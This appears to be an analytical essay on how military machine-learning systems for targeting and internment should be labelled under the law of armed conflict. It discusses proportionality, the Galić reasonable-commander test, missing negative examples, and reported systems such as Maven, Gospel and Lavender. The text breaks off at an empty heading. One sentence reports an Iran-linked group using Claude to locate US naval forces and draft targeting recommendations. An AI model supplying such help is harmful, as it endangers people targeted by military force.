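# Training data for military AI: what examples, and whose judgement, should teach a system the law of armed conflict

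## What does the law require, and what does it mean to train a system on examples?

Armed forces use computer systems to pick out vehicles and buildings in surveillance images, draw up lists of possible targets, and check the identity of people they capture. Engineers build many of the newer systems by machine learning. They collect a large number of past cases with an answer attached to each, rather than writing out rules for the software to follow, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its answers come close to those in the cases. When such a system affects decisions about whom to attack or detain, the answers that people supplied for the past cases must serve as its standard for what the law allows.

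The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight and how they must treat people in enemy hands. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Most of the relevant rules are in two treaties: the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians, and Additional Protocol I of 1977. Both leave much to the judgement of the people on the spot.

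### The rules on attack

The official text of Protocol I appears in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral body that promotes this law and assists victims of war. By April 2010, 169 states had joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its core rules on attack also bind them as customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and accept as obligatory.

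The basic rule is distinction. Under Article 48 of the Protocol, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge can meet both conditions while an armoured column depends on it, and fail them a month later when the front has moved away. When there is doubt, a person counts as a civilian under Article 50, and attackers must presume under Article 52 that a house, a school or a place of worship is not in military use.

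Under Article 51(3), civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The Protocol does not define a direct part. Firing a rocket clearly counts and selling bread to the rocket crew clearly does not, but lawyers have long argued about driving the ammunition truck. The words "for such time" add another difficulty, because the same person may be open to attack one night and protected the next morning.

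Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers assess both the harm and the advantage by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, so the number of people who died does not decide whether the attack was proportionate. The Protocol does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage would justify, and states have never agreed on a ratio.

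Article 57 requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Where several objectives would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. These rules govern how people plan and carry out attacks, so an attack that destroys a genuine arms depot and hurts no civilian can still breach Article 57 if the staff could have checked what the building was but did not.

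### The rules on detention

What an army may do with a captured person depends first on that person's status. Prisoners of war are usually members of the enemy's armed forces, as the ICRC's *Prisoners of war and detainees protected under international humanitarian law* explains, and the capturing side holds them only to keep them out of the fighting. Article 21 of the Third Geneva Convention, as reprinted in the Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), permits the detaining power to "subject prisoners of war to internment" without evidence that each one is dangerous. If there is doubt whether someone who has committed a belligerent act is a prisoner of war, Article 5, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's text, gives that person the Convention's protection until a competent tribunal has decided. All prisoners of war must be released once active hostilities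 have ceased.

Civilians come under a different and stricter regime, internment, meaning detention for security reasons without criminal charge. (The Third Convention uses the same word for prisoners of war, which invites confusion.) The Swiss foreign ministry, the FDFA, publishes the text of the Fourth Convention, and three of its articles matter most:

- Article 42 covers civilians in a party's own territory, such as enemy nationals living there. A state may intern them only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary".
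- Article 43 gives those people a right to have a court or administrative board reconsider the decision as soon as possible, and then at least twice a year.
- Article 78 covers occupied territory. The occupier needs "imperative reasons of security", must follow a regular procedure with a right of appeal, and must have a competent body review the case periodically, if possible every six months.

An army may therefore hold a harmless uniformed clerk for the whole war, but it must release an interned civilian as soon as the reasons for holding him no longer exist. This is a large difference for software. Deciding prisoner-of-war status mostly means classifying people by which force they belonged to. Internment requires making a prediction about one individual, judging whether a milder measure would be enough, and reviewing the decision every few months.

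### What training does

A very simple image classifier might take an aerial photograph of a vehicle and return "tank" or "not a tank". To build it, its makers might start with ten thousand photographs and pay people to mark each one. The mark is called a label, and a photograph with its label is an example. The program works on numbers, so each photograph is described by its features, which are measurable properties. In older programs, engineers chose the features by hand, such as the length of the vehicle or whether a long barrel shows. Modern neural networks start from the brightness of each pixel and develop more complicated features during training.

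The program multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score *p* between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the vehicle is a tank. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the scores worthless. Now write *y* = 1 if the label is "tank" and *y* = 0 if it is not. The error on an example is the gap between *y* and *p*. In the simplest classifier of this type, known as logistic regression, the training procedure responds to each example by changing every weight as follows:

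change in weight = *η* × (*y* − *p*) × *x*

Here *x* is the value of the feature and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a photograph shows a barrel (*x* = 1), the current score is 0.3, and *η* is 0.1. If the label is "tank", the weight on barrels rises by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the next vehicle with a barrel will score slightly higher. The procedure runs through all the photographs many times until the total error stops falling. Large neural networks have millions or billions of weights in many layers and a longer formula, but they learn by the same kind of correction.

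Suppose the annotator had marked the same photograph "not a tank". Then *y* is 0 and the weight falls by 0.03. Nothing else in the calculation changes, and nobody inspects the vehicle, so the program can learn the right answer only from the label. Occasional labelling mistakes do little damage, because thousands of good labels outweigh them. But if the annotators take every self-propelled gun for a tank, the program will do so too. The standard test will not reveal this mistake, because engineers measure error on photographs that they kept out of the training, and the same annotators labelled those.

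Somebody also has to choose the threshold score above which the program reports a tank. With a lower threshold, the program misses fewer tanks but reports more tractors as tanks. The Protocol's rules on doubt are relevant to that choice when the possible target is a person or a school. But the threshold has to be a number, and the rules do not define how much doubt is enough.

Two variations on this procedure matter for military use. One is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A large language model, for example, has already learned from very large amounts of text to continue and answer text. It might learn to write like a legal memorandum if it is fine-tuned on a few thousand of them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported early deployments of "military-tuned frontier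 AI models" at the Pentagon. That may well mean fine-tuning, though people also use "tuned" for lighter adjustments, such as standing instructions, that don't change the model's weights.

The other variation is imitation, in which the label is what a person did. The examples could be old strike proposals, each with the legal adviser's decision. The error is then the difference between the program's answer and the adviser's, so if the adviser was wrong, the program scores better by giving the same wrong answer. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, has a related worry about AI that merely copies current military tasks. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that such AI "can speed up that type of error".

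Not all military software learns this way. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) notes that armed forces have used computerised aids for decades, most of them rule-based. Its illustrations include a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. If the program gives a wrong range, an engineer can read the formula and find the fault. A trained classifier has no such formula, only a mass of weights and the examples that produced them, so the choice of examples deserves close attention.

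### Three kinds of system

Object recognition does what the tank classifier does, on a larger scale. The program identifies what is in images, radar returns or sound recordings. Biometric matching, which compares a face, an iris or a fingerprint with a stored one, is similar. The labels take a lot of work to produce, but a person with good enough access could check whether they are correct.

Some programs take facts about a person and return a risk score, a number for how likely he is to be a fighter or a threat. Courts in some countries already use similar scores for bail, sentencing and parole. Jelena Pejic, a former senior legal adviser at the ICRC, describes in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* how a military might apply the method to internment, with past activity, associations, social media and intelligence reports as the features. The correct label is much less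 clear for a person than for a tank, because a photograph can't show whether someone is a security threat. The best-known case in targeting is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza.

Decision-support systems analyse data and make recommendations, while a person formally decides. They can combine the outputs of object recognition and risk scoring with other intelligence on a map, and propose targets, weapons or courses of action. Militaries have used large language models mainly in these systems, to search and summarise large amounts of material. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the name "support" implies that a system strengthens the human decision, and they find many instances in which it seems to weaken it.

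### What is publicly known of their use

The fullest public record concerns the Maven Smart System, the American military's main platform for intelligence and targeting data, which Palantir operates. According to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), work on Maven began in 2017, Palantir stepped in after Google withdrew in 2018, and NATO acquired the system in March 2025. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. In a March 2026 video, the chief's office showed how the software identifies potential targets and moves them into a queue for military leaders to consider.

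The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes average about one target every minute and a half. We can't infer from this how long anybody spent on each, because many officers work in parallel and planners can prepare a list well in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, still told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

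In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that, according to several people familiar with the operations, tools such as Claude, Anthropic's language model, had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Both statements can be true, because a person may approve every strike but see only the targets that software has put forward. The dispute is therefore about how much checking that person does before approving a strike. Lyngaas also found that the law places no explicit limits on where in the targeting process a military may use AI. It holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use.

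On 5 October 2026, after a long dispute with Anthropic, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using the company's products. The BBC's sources said that Claude had been part of Maven and in use against Iran until the week before, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The Pentagon has contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. In June, a senior Pentagon official claimed that xAI's model Grok had also been used in strikes on Iran, according to a Turkish report, Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked group had used Claude to locate US naval forces from public information and to draft targeting recommendations.

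The most serious case in which people suspect AI played a part is the strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media have reported at least 168 children killed. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but AI's role has not been established. In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role, and by 26 November the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation.

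The public record on detention is much thinner, except on biometrics. Pejic recounts that coalition forces in Afghanistan took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of almost nine million people and used them to screen detainees against watchlists. Beyond that, she found hardly any public trace of AI in military detention, and no publicly confirmed case of a detention decision driven fully by an algorithm. Her post dates from early February 2026 at the latest, and armies may keep such uses secret, so her finding does not prove that no army has tried it.

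### Factual and evaluative questions

Whether a photograph shows a tank is a factual question. If two annotators disagree, one of them is right, even if nobody can inspect the vehicle during the war. Whether the expected deaths of eight people in neighbouring flats would be excessive in relation to the destruction of a radar is an evaluative question. Two military lawyers can agree on the blast radius, the number of residents and the radar's use to the enemy, and still give opposite answers. Inspecting the site would not show which of them is mistaken. The training formula treats both questions the same way, with *y* equal to 1 or 0, even though the tank label records a property of the vehicle and the radar label records an annotator's judgement.

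Most of the legal tests contain both factual and evaluative questions. The expected number of civilian deaths is a forecast that investigators can sometimes compare with what happened, but whether those deaths would be "excessive" is an evaluation. What a detained man did last month is a fact, but deciding whether his internment is "absolutely necessary" requires at least some judgement. The boundary is sometimes blurred. Whether driving an ammunition truck amounts to a direct part in hostilities depends partly on the facts and partly on what that phrase ought to cover. Even so, one can usually separate what the driver carried, where and when, from the legal conclusion.

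Factual questions can still be hard. If outdated intelligence did cause the strike on Minab, the error was a factual one about what a building was on a particular day. Better cameras and fresher records would help with such errors, but they would not resolve a disagreement about what is excessive. Pejic doubts that anyone can train an algorithm on a standard such as humane treatment, which is vague by design, and she quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who says that models "need precision in order to be built". I think developers can get as much precision as they want by requiring people to answer yes or no to each case. But that precision comes from the people who answered, and a different group might have answered differently.

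## What should each example record, and what should its label say?

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has proposed a way to train military software on past cases while leaving the legal decisions to lawyers. *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2022), her short account, divides the work into three phases. First, programmers and lawyers identify the rules that govern the operation and the facts that matter most for the prediction they want. Next, the programmers turn those facts into features, with advice from lawyers and military operators, and train the system on past cases that contain them. In the third phase, the system is used and returns a prediction about a person or object, with a confidence level. A military lawyer then decides whether the person or object meets the legal test and advises the commander.

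One of her illustrations comes from detention. A military wants to predict whether someone poses an "imperative threat to security", a phrase close to the Fourth Geneva Convention's test for interning civilians in occupied territory. Deeks suggests that the features might include:

- known suspicious or hostile actions
- age
- past detentions
- associations with organised armed groups or other hostile actors
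- past employment
- tribal relationships
- communications networks

Each past case would then be a row in a table, with an entry for every feature and a label at the end.

Of these features, a hostile act could justify internment, but age and tribe could not. They improve the prediction only if they were correlated with the label among earlier detainees. "Past detentions" records what some other officer decided, perhaps wrongly. Deeks (2019), in *Detaining by algorithm*, reports that several people had called such systems unfair because they judge a person by what others did. She accepts that the complaint is relevant in war, since a state may detain someone only for that person's own activities. She replies that the statistics may predict better than an unaided officer, that the recommendation may be to release, and that judges silently compare defendants with earlier ones anyway. That is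 a fair defence of using group statistics to forecast behaviour, but it does not make a man's tribe a ground for interning him, and a lawyer who receives only the final score can't tell how much the man's tribe contributed to it.

### Precise labels for vague rules

Venkatasubramanian (2019), the computer scientist Pejic quotes on precision, raised a more basic difficulty with the label. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions leave a great deal to judgement, and he suggests that this may be deliberate. Vague wording leaves room for context and expertise, lets commanders defend a decision later by appealing to their own experience in reading the situation, and helps states agree on a treaty. But training needs an exact answer for each example, and he doubts that exact answers can exist for rules of this kind.

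He fears that designers will settle for "illusory precision", making arbitrary exact choices or leaving programmers to make them, and then describing the finished system as though it respected the legal principle. Suppose someone tells annotators to mark any strike on a mid-level commander as excessive if planners expected more than five civilian deaths. The law contains no such number. After training, the user sees "proportionate: 0.92", and nobody can find the threshold of five in the model's weights or challenge it. Deeks points out that the American program TurboTax produces reliable legal conclusions about what people owe, but tax law itself specifies most of the numbers.

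In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) expects the same pressure to make the law more specific. He argues that states that want to use AI in targeting will have to quantify the rules, and so clarify how they apply them. He thinks statistical certainty, at probability levels that militaries set in advance, will probably replace the standard of the reasonable commander acting in good faith, and that this will also influence human decisions. Direct participation in hostilities depends partly on intent, which is hard to establish, so he finds it plausible that militaries will deduce it from observable behaviour.

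Writing the rules out by hand may well force engineers to clarify them, but training on examples does not. A state can give ten lawyers ten thousand old files, collect their yes and no answers, and never write down what they took "excessive" to mean. Any clarification would have to come from written instructions to the annotators, and other states would learn of it only if the government published them. Behaviour that stands in for intent would also be a proxy label, which is a recorded fact used in place of the thing that matters. If the record shows only that a man drives to a launch site every evening, he may be delivering rockets or bread, and the label could misstate his intent.

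Deeks concedes that programmers have found it very difficult to translate abstract, context-dependent legal concepts into code, but she argues that they don't need to. In what she calls a "law-algorithm-law process", developers consider the law when they choose what to predict, the system makes the prediction, and a person then applies the law. If the process works as she describes, lawyers interpret the vague terms and the software predicts only facts.

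### When the label is already a legal conclusion

Whether that answer works depends on what the system predicts. Deeks mentions software that would report whether someone is holding a weapon. That label is factual, if we leave aside whether the person's pose is "hostile". The lawyer learns a new fact and still decides the legal question herself. But the same post also mentions predicting a person's legal status and whether an attack would be proportional. Those are legal questions, as is whether a detainee is an "imperative threat". *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (Deeks 2020), the book chapter behind the post, gives the goal as "law-sensitive, data-driven algorithmic recommendations". A recommendation to intern someone already includes a judgement that the facts justify internment.

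The labels for such predictions would have to come from old files in which an officer or a review board wrote "threat" or "no threat". If 100 files describe people with identical features and 90 are labelled "threat", the training formula raises the score *p* in proportion to 1 − *p* for each of the 90 and lowers it in proportion to *p* for each of the other 10. These corrections cancel out when 90 × (1 − *p*) = 10 × *p*, or *p* = 0.9, so a new detainee with the same features will score 0.9.

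The score of 0.9 is the share of similar people whom earlier boards called dangerous, not the probability that he is dangerous. If the boards were overcautious, and only 20 of the 100 would ever have attacked anyone, the score would still be 0.9. A lawyer who treats it as evidence is counting her predecessors' opinions a second time, perhaps without realising it. Deeks's suggestion to show users only high-confidence recommendations doesn't help here, because high confidence means only that the earlier officials agreed with one another.

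Deeks herself has doubts about these labels. She observes that a military would need data on people who were "threats" and "non-threats", and that nobody is likely to have tested those data as rigorously as a criminal conviction. More rigorous testing would improve the facts in the files, but the label would still be a legal conclusion, and the lawyer at the end of the process would still receive an answer to the question she is supposed to decide.

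A better repair is to predict something that people can observe, such as whether a detainee returns to the fight. Deeks (2018), in *Predicting Enemies*, says that militaries mainly want to know whether a detainee is likely to do so, and that an army gathers information about how the people it releases behave. Armies can observe returns only among those they release. Deeks's answer holds for this label, because a lawyer who is told there is a 30 per cent chance of return must still decide whether that makes internment imperative and whether a milder measure would be enough.

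For attacks, likewise, software might forecast how many people will be in a building at two in the morning, or which walls a bomb will bring down, and leave a lawyer to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. But some facts that a military needs to judge are hard for a programmer to quantify. Deeks's examples include a detainee's commitment to his armed group and whether his family would encourage or discourage his return to it.

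### Four things a label could record

If a military still wants a system to assess whether attacks are lawful, and starts to label its old strike files, it has four obvious choices for the label.

The label could record **what was approved**. This is the easiest option, because the decision is usually already in the file. The system would learn to predict what this military's officers approve, which is only a proxy for what is lawful. Officers may refuse a lawful strike because they have no aircraft to spare or because it would embarrass an ally, and they may approve an unlawful one.

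The label could record **what happened**, such as whether the bomb destroyed the target and how many civilians died. This is a factual label, provided that someone counted the deaths.

The label could record **what an inquiry found**. Investigators have more time than the officers who approved the strike, and may have witnesses. But they examine few strikes, and they answer only the question in their mandate. An acquittal, for example, means that prosecutors did not prove a crime, so the attack may still have been unlawful.

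Finally, it could record **whether the attack was lawful on the information available** at the time. Nobody can copy this label from a database, so a qualified person has to reconstruct what the commander knew and could have known, and then make the legal judgement.

Venkatasubramanian describes machine learning in this area as "entirely circular" in one sense, because it learns what is right from somebody's earlier decision about what was right. That applies to the fourth label too, and a group of annotators could get the law wrong in case after case. But the annotators are at least answering the legal question, while the officer who approved the strike may have been answering a different one. No legal conclusion follows from a casualty count until someone decides how many deaths are too many.

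### The reasonable commander in the Galić judgement

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994, while its forces shelled and sniped at the city. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, convicted him in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003). In a much-quoted test of proportionality, the trial judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available to him, "could have expected excessive civilian casualties to result from the attack".

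This is a fuller version of the reasonable commander standard. A court must consider the circumstances the real attacker faced, so it may not treat an officer who had ten minutes and one drone feed as though he had a week and a team of analysts. But it must judge the attack by what a hypothetical reasonable person would have expected in those circumstances. A careless officer cannot defend himself by showing that he sincerely expected no casualties, because a reasonable person would have read the report on his desk.

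The test also depends on what could be expected before the attack. The ICTY's own summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), notes that the rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipated" and does not refer to the damage or military advantage that actually resulted. It cites Germany's declaration, on ratifying Protocol I, that nobody should judge the decision with hindsight. The judges applied this to one of the shellings in the indictment. They held that, at the planning stage, the attack would clearly have been expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, although half of the victims were soldiers and one might have argued from the casualty list alone that the attack was tolerable.

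They reasoned similarly about distinction. According to the judgement, nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person is a combatant. On that wording, an attacker who shoots at a stranger on a hunch breaks the rule even if the stranger turns out to be a fighter.

Outcomes make poor labels for lawfulness because they mix what the commander should have foreseen with what he could not have known. The number of deaths may depend, for example, on a bus that arrives half a minute after the missile leaves the aircraft, or on a fuse that fails.

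### Two invented strikes

In an invented case, two strikes offer the same military advantage. Planners expect strike A to kill two civilians, but it kills nine. They expect strike B to kill nine civilians, but it kills none. Assume for now that both estimates were reasonable, that the staff took the same precautions for each strike, and that deaths are the only harm.

| Label | Strike A: expected 2, killed 9 | Strike B: expected 9, killed 0 | Which strike looks better |
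|---|---|---|---|
| What was approved | Approved | Approved | Neither |
| What happened | Nine civilians dead | No civilians dead | B |
| What an inquiry found | Depends on the question it asked | Probably no inquiry | Unclear, often B |
| Lawful on the information available | Lawful if B was lawful, and possibly even if B was not | Unlawful if A was unlawful, and possibly even if A was not | A, or neither |

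A label based on approval cannot distinguish the two strikes, because both went ahead and so somebody must have approved both. A label based on an inquiry's finding depends on whether anyone investigates and what test they apply. Nine deaths will probably lead to an investigation of A, while nobody has much reason to investigate B. Investigators who ask only whether the strike killed civilians will find against A, but if they apply the Galić test, they may well clear it. Either way B has no finding, and a developer who codes "no finding" as "lawful" will have given B a clean record because it killed nobody.

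The last row of the table needs explaining. Let *T* be the highest number of expected deaths that would not be excessive for this military advantage. Nobody knows *T*, and lawyers would disagree about it, but there are only three possibilities. If *T* is below 2, both strikes were unlawful. If it is at least 2 but below 9, A was lawful and B was not. If it is 9 or more, both were lawful. A developer who marks strikes as bad when the death toll exceeds some limit, whether that limit is one death or eight, will mark A as bad and B as good, but no value of *T* makes A unlawful and B lawful.

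Over thousands of strikes, such luck would partly even out. If the estimates are sound, strikes with an expected toll of two will kill two civilians on average, and a system trained on the death tolls will learn something close to expected harm. That forecast would be useful, but it would not determine what harm is excessive. Comparing estimates with results can also show that a staff regularly underestimates civilian harm, and a reasonable commander who knew this could not keep relying on its estimates. Outcomes should therefore be used as labels for a model that forecasts civilian harm, but not for one that assesses lawfulness.

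Strike A would look almost as bad as B if drone footage from that morning had shown several families moving into the building and nobody on the staff had opened the footage. A reasonable person would have watched it and expected, say, eight deaths, and the legal label depends on that expected figure. The nine actual deaths don't affect this assessment, which would be the same if the bomb had failed to explode.

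### What the record has to contain

If the label is to follow the Galić test, a strike file must preserve the information as it stood before the attack, as well as the coordinates, target type and result. It must give the date of each item, since a photograph of a barracks may be four years old. It should also include material that the staff could have consulted but did not, like the drone footage in strike A. So that annotators can apply Article 57, the file must record the planners' estimates of civilian harm and military advantage, and the other targets or weapons they considered. Annotators should preferably not see the casualty figures, because people who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it differently.

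A single label for the whole attack would also hide the reason for the judgement. If the annotator writes only "unlawful" because nobody verified the target, nothing in the label links the fault to verification, and the model may learn to associate it with the type of building or the hour of the day. Separate labels for distinction, proportionality and precautions would at least show which rule was broken, and the factual findings behind each label should have their own fields.

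Some of the law is difficult to express as any kind of label. Venkatasubramanian notes that the rules on detention set out a detailed process, and that following it is supposed to be part of what makes the result fair. Computer scientists normally test software by its outputs alone. Two detainees might both be labelled "internment justified" although one had a hearing with an appeal and the other had neither. The developers could add the hearing as a feature, which would help an auditor, but even software that always predicted the board's answer correctly would not give anyone a hearing.

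Afina (2024), in *Combat Code Compliance*, a doctoral thesis on AI in targeting, regards data as a key point at which states can work towards compliance before they deploy a system. The records described here would be expensive, and may be impossible to reconstruct for old strikes if nobody kept the information at the time. A military could start keeping them now for future strikes.

### Recognising only what is protected

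A developer can avoid some of these problems by training a system to recognise only people and objects that nobody may attack. Athena AI, from an Australian company of the same name, takes this approach. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that identifies signs of surrender, non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of injury. When it finds one, it alerts the operator that the person or object is not a permissible target.

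Athena AI's developers began with scenarios of difficult decisions on limited intelligence, which came from a former legal officer of the Australian forces. Academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed the scenarios, and the developers used them to work out the user interface and the rules the software would need. Workshops with philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months in light of the neural network's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers. Athena AI therefore applies the law largely through written rules that a lawyer can read and dispute, while the classifier supplies observations such as a red cross on a roof.

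The article is weak evidence that this works. Bornstein is from the company, and the article describes how the team designed the product but gives no accuracy figures. Roberson and colleagues leave a robust review, through testing and evaluation, for future work.

The labels also differ in how much judgement they require. Two annotators will nearly always agree on a red cross, but they are more likely to disagree on "non-combatant" because civilian status is not visible in the way an emblem is. The Galić judgement allows an attacker to consider clothing, activity, age and sex, and repeats Article 50's rule on doubt. An annotator who marks a man in a photograph as a non-combatant, or leaves him unmarked, has already made part of the attacker's assessment. Injury is similarly hard to label. Vestner cites the view that a wounded fighter is protected if he needs medical help and commits no hostile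 act, but a picture of a bandaged man may not show whether he meets either condition.

The absence of an alert may mean that nobody protected is present, or that the classifier has missed someone. If it recognises 95 out of every 100 protected people (an invented figure), the other five will appear on the screen without a warning, and an operator who assumes that anyone without a warning is unprotected will treat them as targets. Roberson and colleagues sensibly want operators to be trained in when to trust the system and when to cross-check it, but operators can only apply that training if they have time.

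Athena AI can also show the probability of blast damage. Near a radar site, it might help an operator notice eight residents in the neighbouring flats and see how likely the blast is to reach them. But it has not learned to judge whether destroying the radar would justify their deaths.

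## What would a targeting system learn from records of past campaigns?

An army that carries out many air strikes builds up thousands of real examples, because its staff keep a file on each target. The best-known attempt to train software on such examples is Israeli. JINSA is a Washington think tank that favours close military ties between the United States and Israel. Its *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021) studies the 11-day war of May 2021 against Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. It reports that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used machine learning to find the patterns of likely Hamas targets, such as rocket launchers and command posts. The IDF hit at least as many targets in those 11 days as in the 50 days of fighting in 2014.

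### What a strike file contains

Most strike files are secret, but published accounts give a rough idea of their contents. The files begin with intelligence, which for the Israeli target folders of 2021 came from sources including drones, F-35 aircraft and seismic sensors along the border, according to JINSA. Over several years, these and other sources supplied billions of pieces of information on the organisation, infrastructure and daily activities of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

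A file also shows what people concluded from the intelligence. The Gospel, an Israeli system, generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer puts the ones that pass into a "target bank", according to the NZ Herald. The file may also include an estimate of civilian harm. Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that in earlier wars their colleagues spent a lot of time checking how many people were in a house, and wrote the expected number of civilian deaths in the target file. His article, carried by Green Social Thought, also describes the last item, a damage assessment after the strike, which recorded whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him.

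Such a file records features, a decision and an outcome, as a training example should, but it seldom separates the decision's several causes. One cause is the limit on expected civilian deaths. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led war against Islamic State, said in 2021 that this limit was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for one on Osama bin Laden. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of US Central Command. Abraham's sources said that in Gaza, after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, officers could at first accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas fighter, and that the number later dropped to five and then rose again.

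The IDF disputes this. Its spokesman said that nobody in Hamas "was automatically approved for attack with an expected 15-20 casualties" (The Washington Times, 2024). But if Abraham's sources are right, a proposal to kill a junior fighter and ten civilians would have been within the limit in the first week, above it in the second and possibly within it again later, although the law of armed conflict did not change in those weeks. Suppose the records hold 100 such proposals, 60 of them from periods with the higher limit. A system trained on the decisions will give the next one a score of 0.6, which reflects only how long each limit was in force.

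Shortages affect the records in a similar way. One of Abraham's sources said that the army would not attack a junior fighter in a high-rise because it would have needed an expensive bomb. Another said that the strikes on junior fighters ended mainly to save ammunition. A developer who labels these cases "not attacked" will group them with targets that a lawyer refused, and the system may learn that the law protects fighters in high-rises.

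Even when lawyers did decide, they applied their own government's reading of the law. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* recounts that for years the Pentagon rejected the presumption of civilian status in Article 50 in its Law of War Manual. It asked commanders only to decide in good faith on the available information. The Pentagon changed that passage in 2023, so earlier American files contain decisions that lawyers made under the old rule.

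The IDF has described its aim for the Gospel as "a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification performed by a person". That aim is sensible if the person is only identifying an object such as a rocket launcher, but if he is also applying that week's targeting policy, a system that matches him perfectly will have learned the policy too.

### The rejected targets that nobody kept

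JINSA's study is very favourable to Israel's use of AI, but it reports that the IDF had no data to teach its algorithms what is not a target, because nobody had kept records of the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) repeats the finding and adds that this gap had biased the system's training. JINSA had no obvious reason to invent a weakness in a programme it admired, so the claim is credible, though the study gives no figures and does not identify the system. There seems to be no public account of whether the IDF has kept such records since.

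This fault is called missing negatives. In the training formula from the first section, each weight changes in proportion to *y* − *p*. If every example is a target, *y* is always 1, the difference is always positive, and the scores rise until the program calls everything a target. Developers therefore need negative examples. If the rejected cases are gone, the easiest substitute is a random sample of buildings or people, assuming that nearly all of them are harmless.

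An invented example shows what goes wrong. Analysts look at 1,000 suspicious buildings and find that 300 are military objectives and 700 are not. Heavy traffic at night made the analysts suspicious, so it occurs at 270 of the 300 objectives but also at 560 of the 700 harmless buildings, which include bakeries and clinics. Only 2 per cent of ordinary buildings have it.

With the rejected buildings in the training data, 270 of the 830 examples with night traffic are objectives, so night traffic alone gives a building a score of 270/830, or about 0.33. Suppose the army deletes the 700 rejected files and the developers replace them with 700 random buildings, 14 of which have night traffic. The score rises to 270/284, or about 0.95. The program has learned to tell a military objective from an ordinary house, but the analysts need help telling one from a bakery, and the program would wrongly give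 a bakery with night traffic that same score.

The usual test won't expose the problem, because the developers will take its negative examples from the same random buildings. Use in the field may make the problem worse. JINSA praises a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms became better at detecting targets as they found patterns in existing data and applied them to new data. If the IDF adds each confirmed target to the training data and discards each rejection, the program isn't corrected when it wrongly proposes a bakery, and an analyst who wrongly approves one reinforces the error.

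A rejection is only an analyst's opinion. Some of the 700 buildings may have been well-hidden command posts, in which case keeping their files in the training data would teach the system to overlook similar ones. But someone has at least examined these buildings, unlike those in a random sample.

### The civilian deaths that nobody counted

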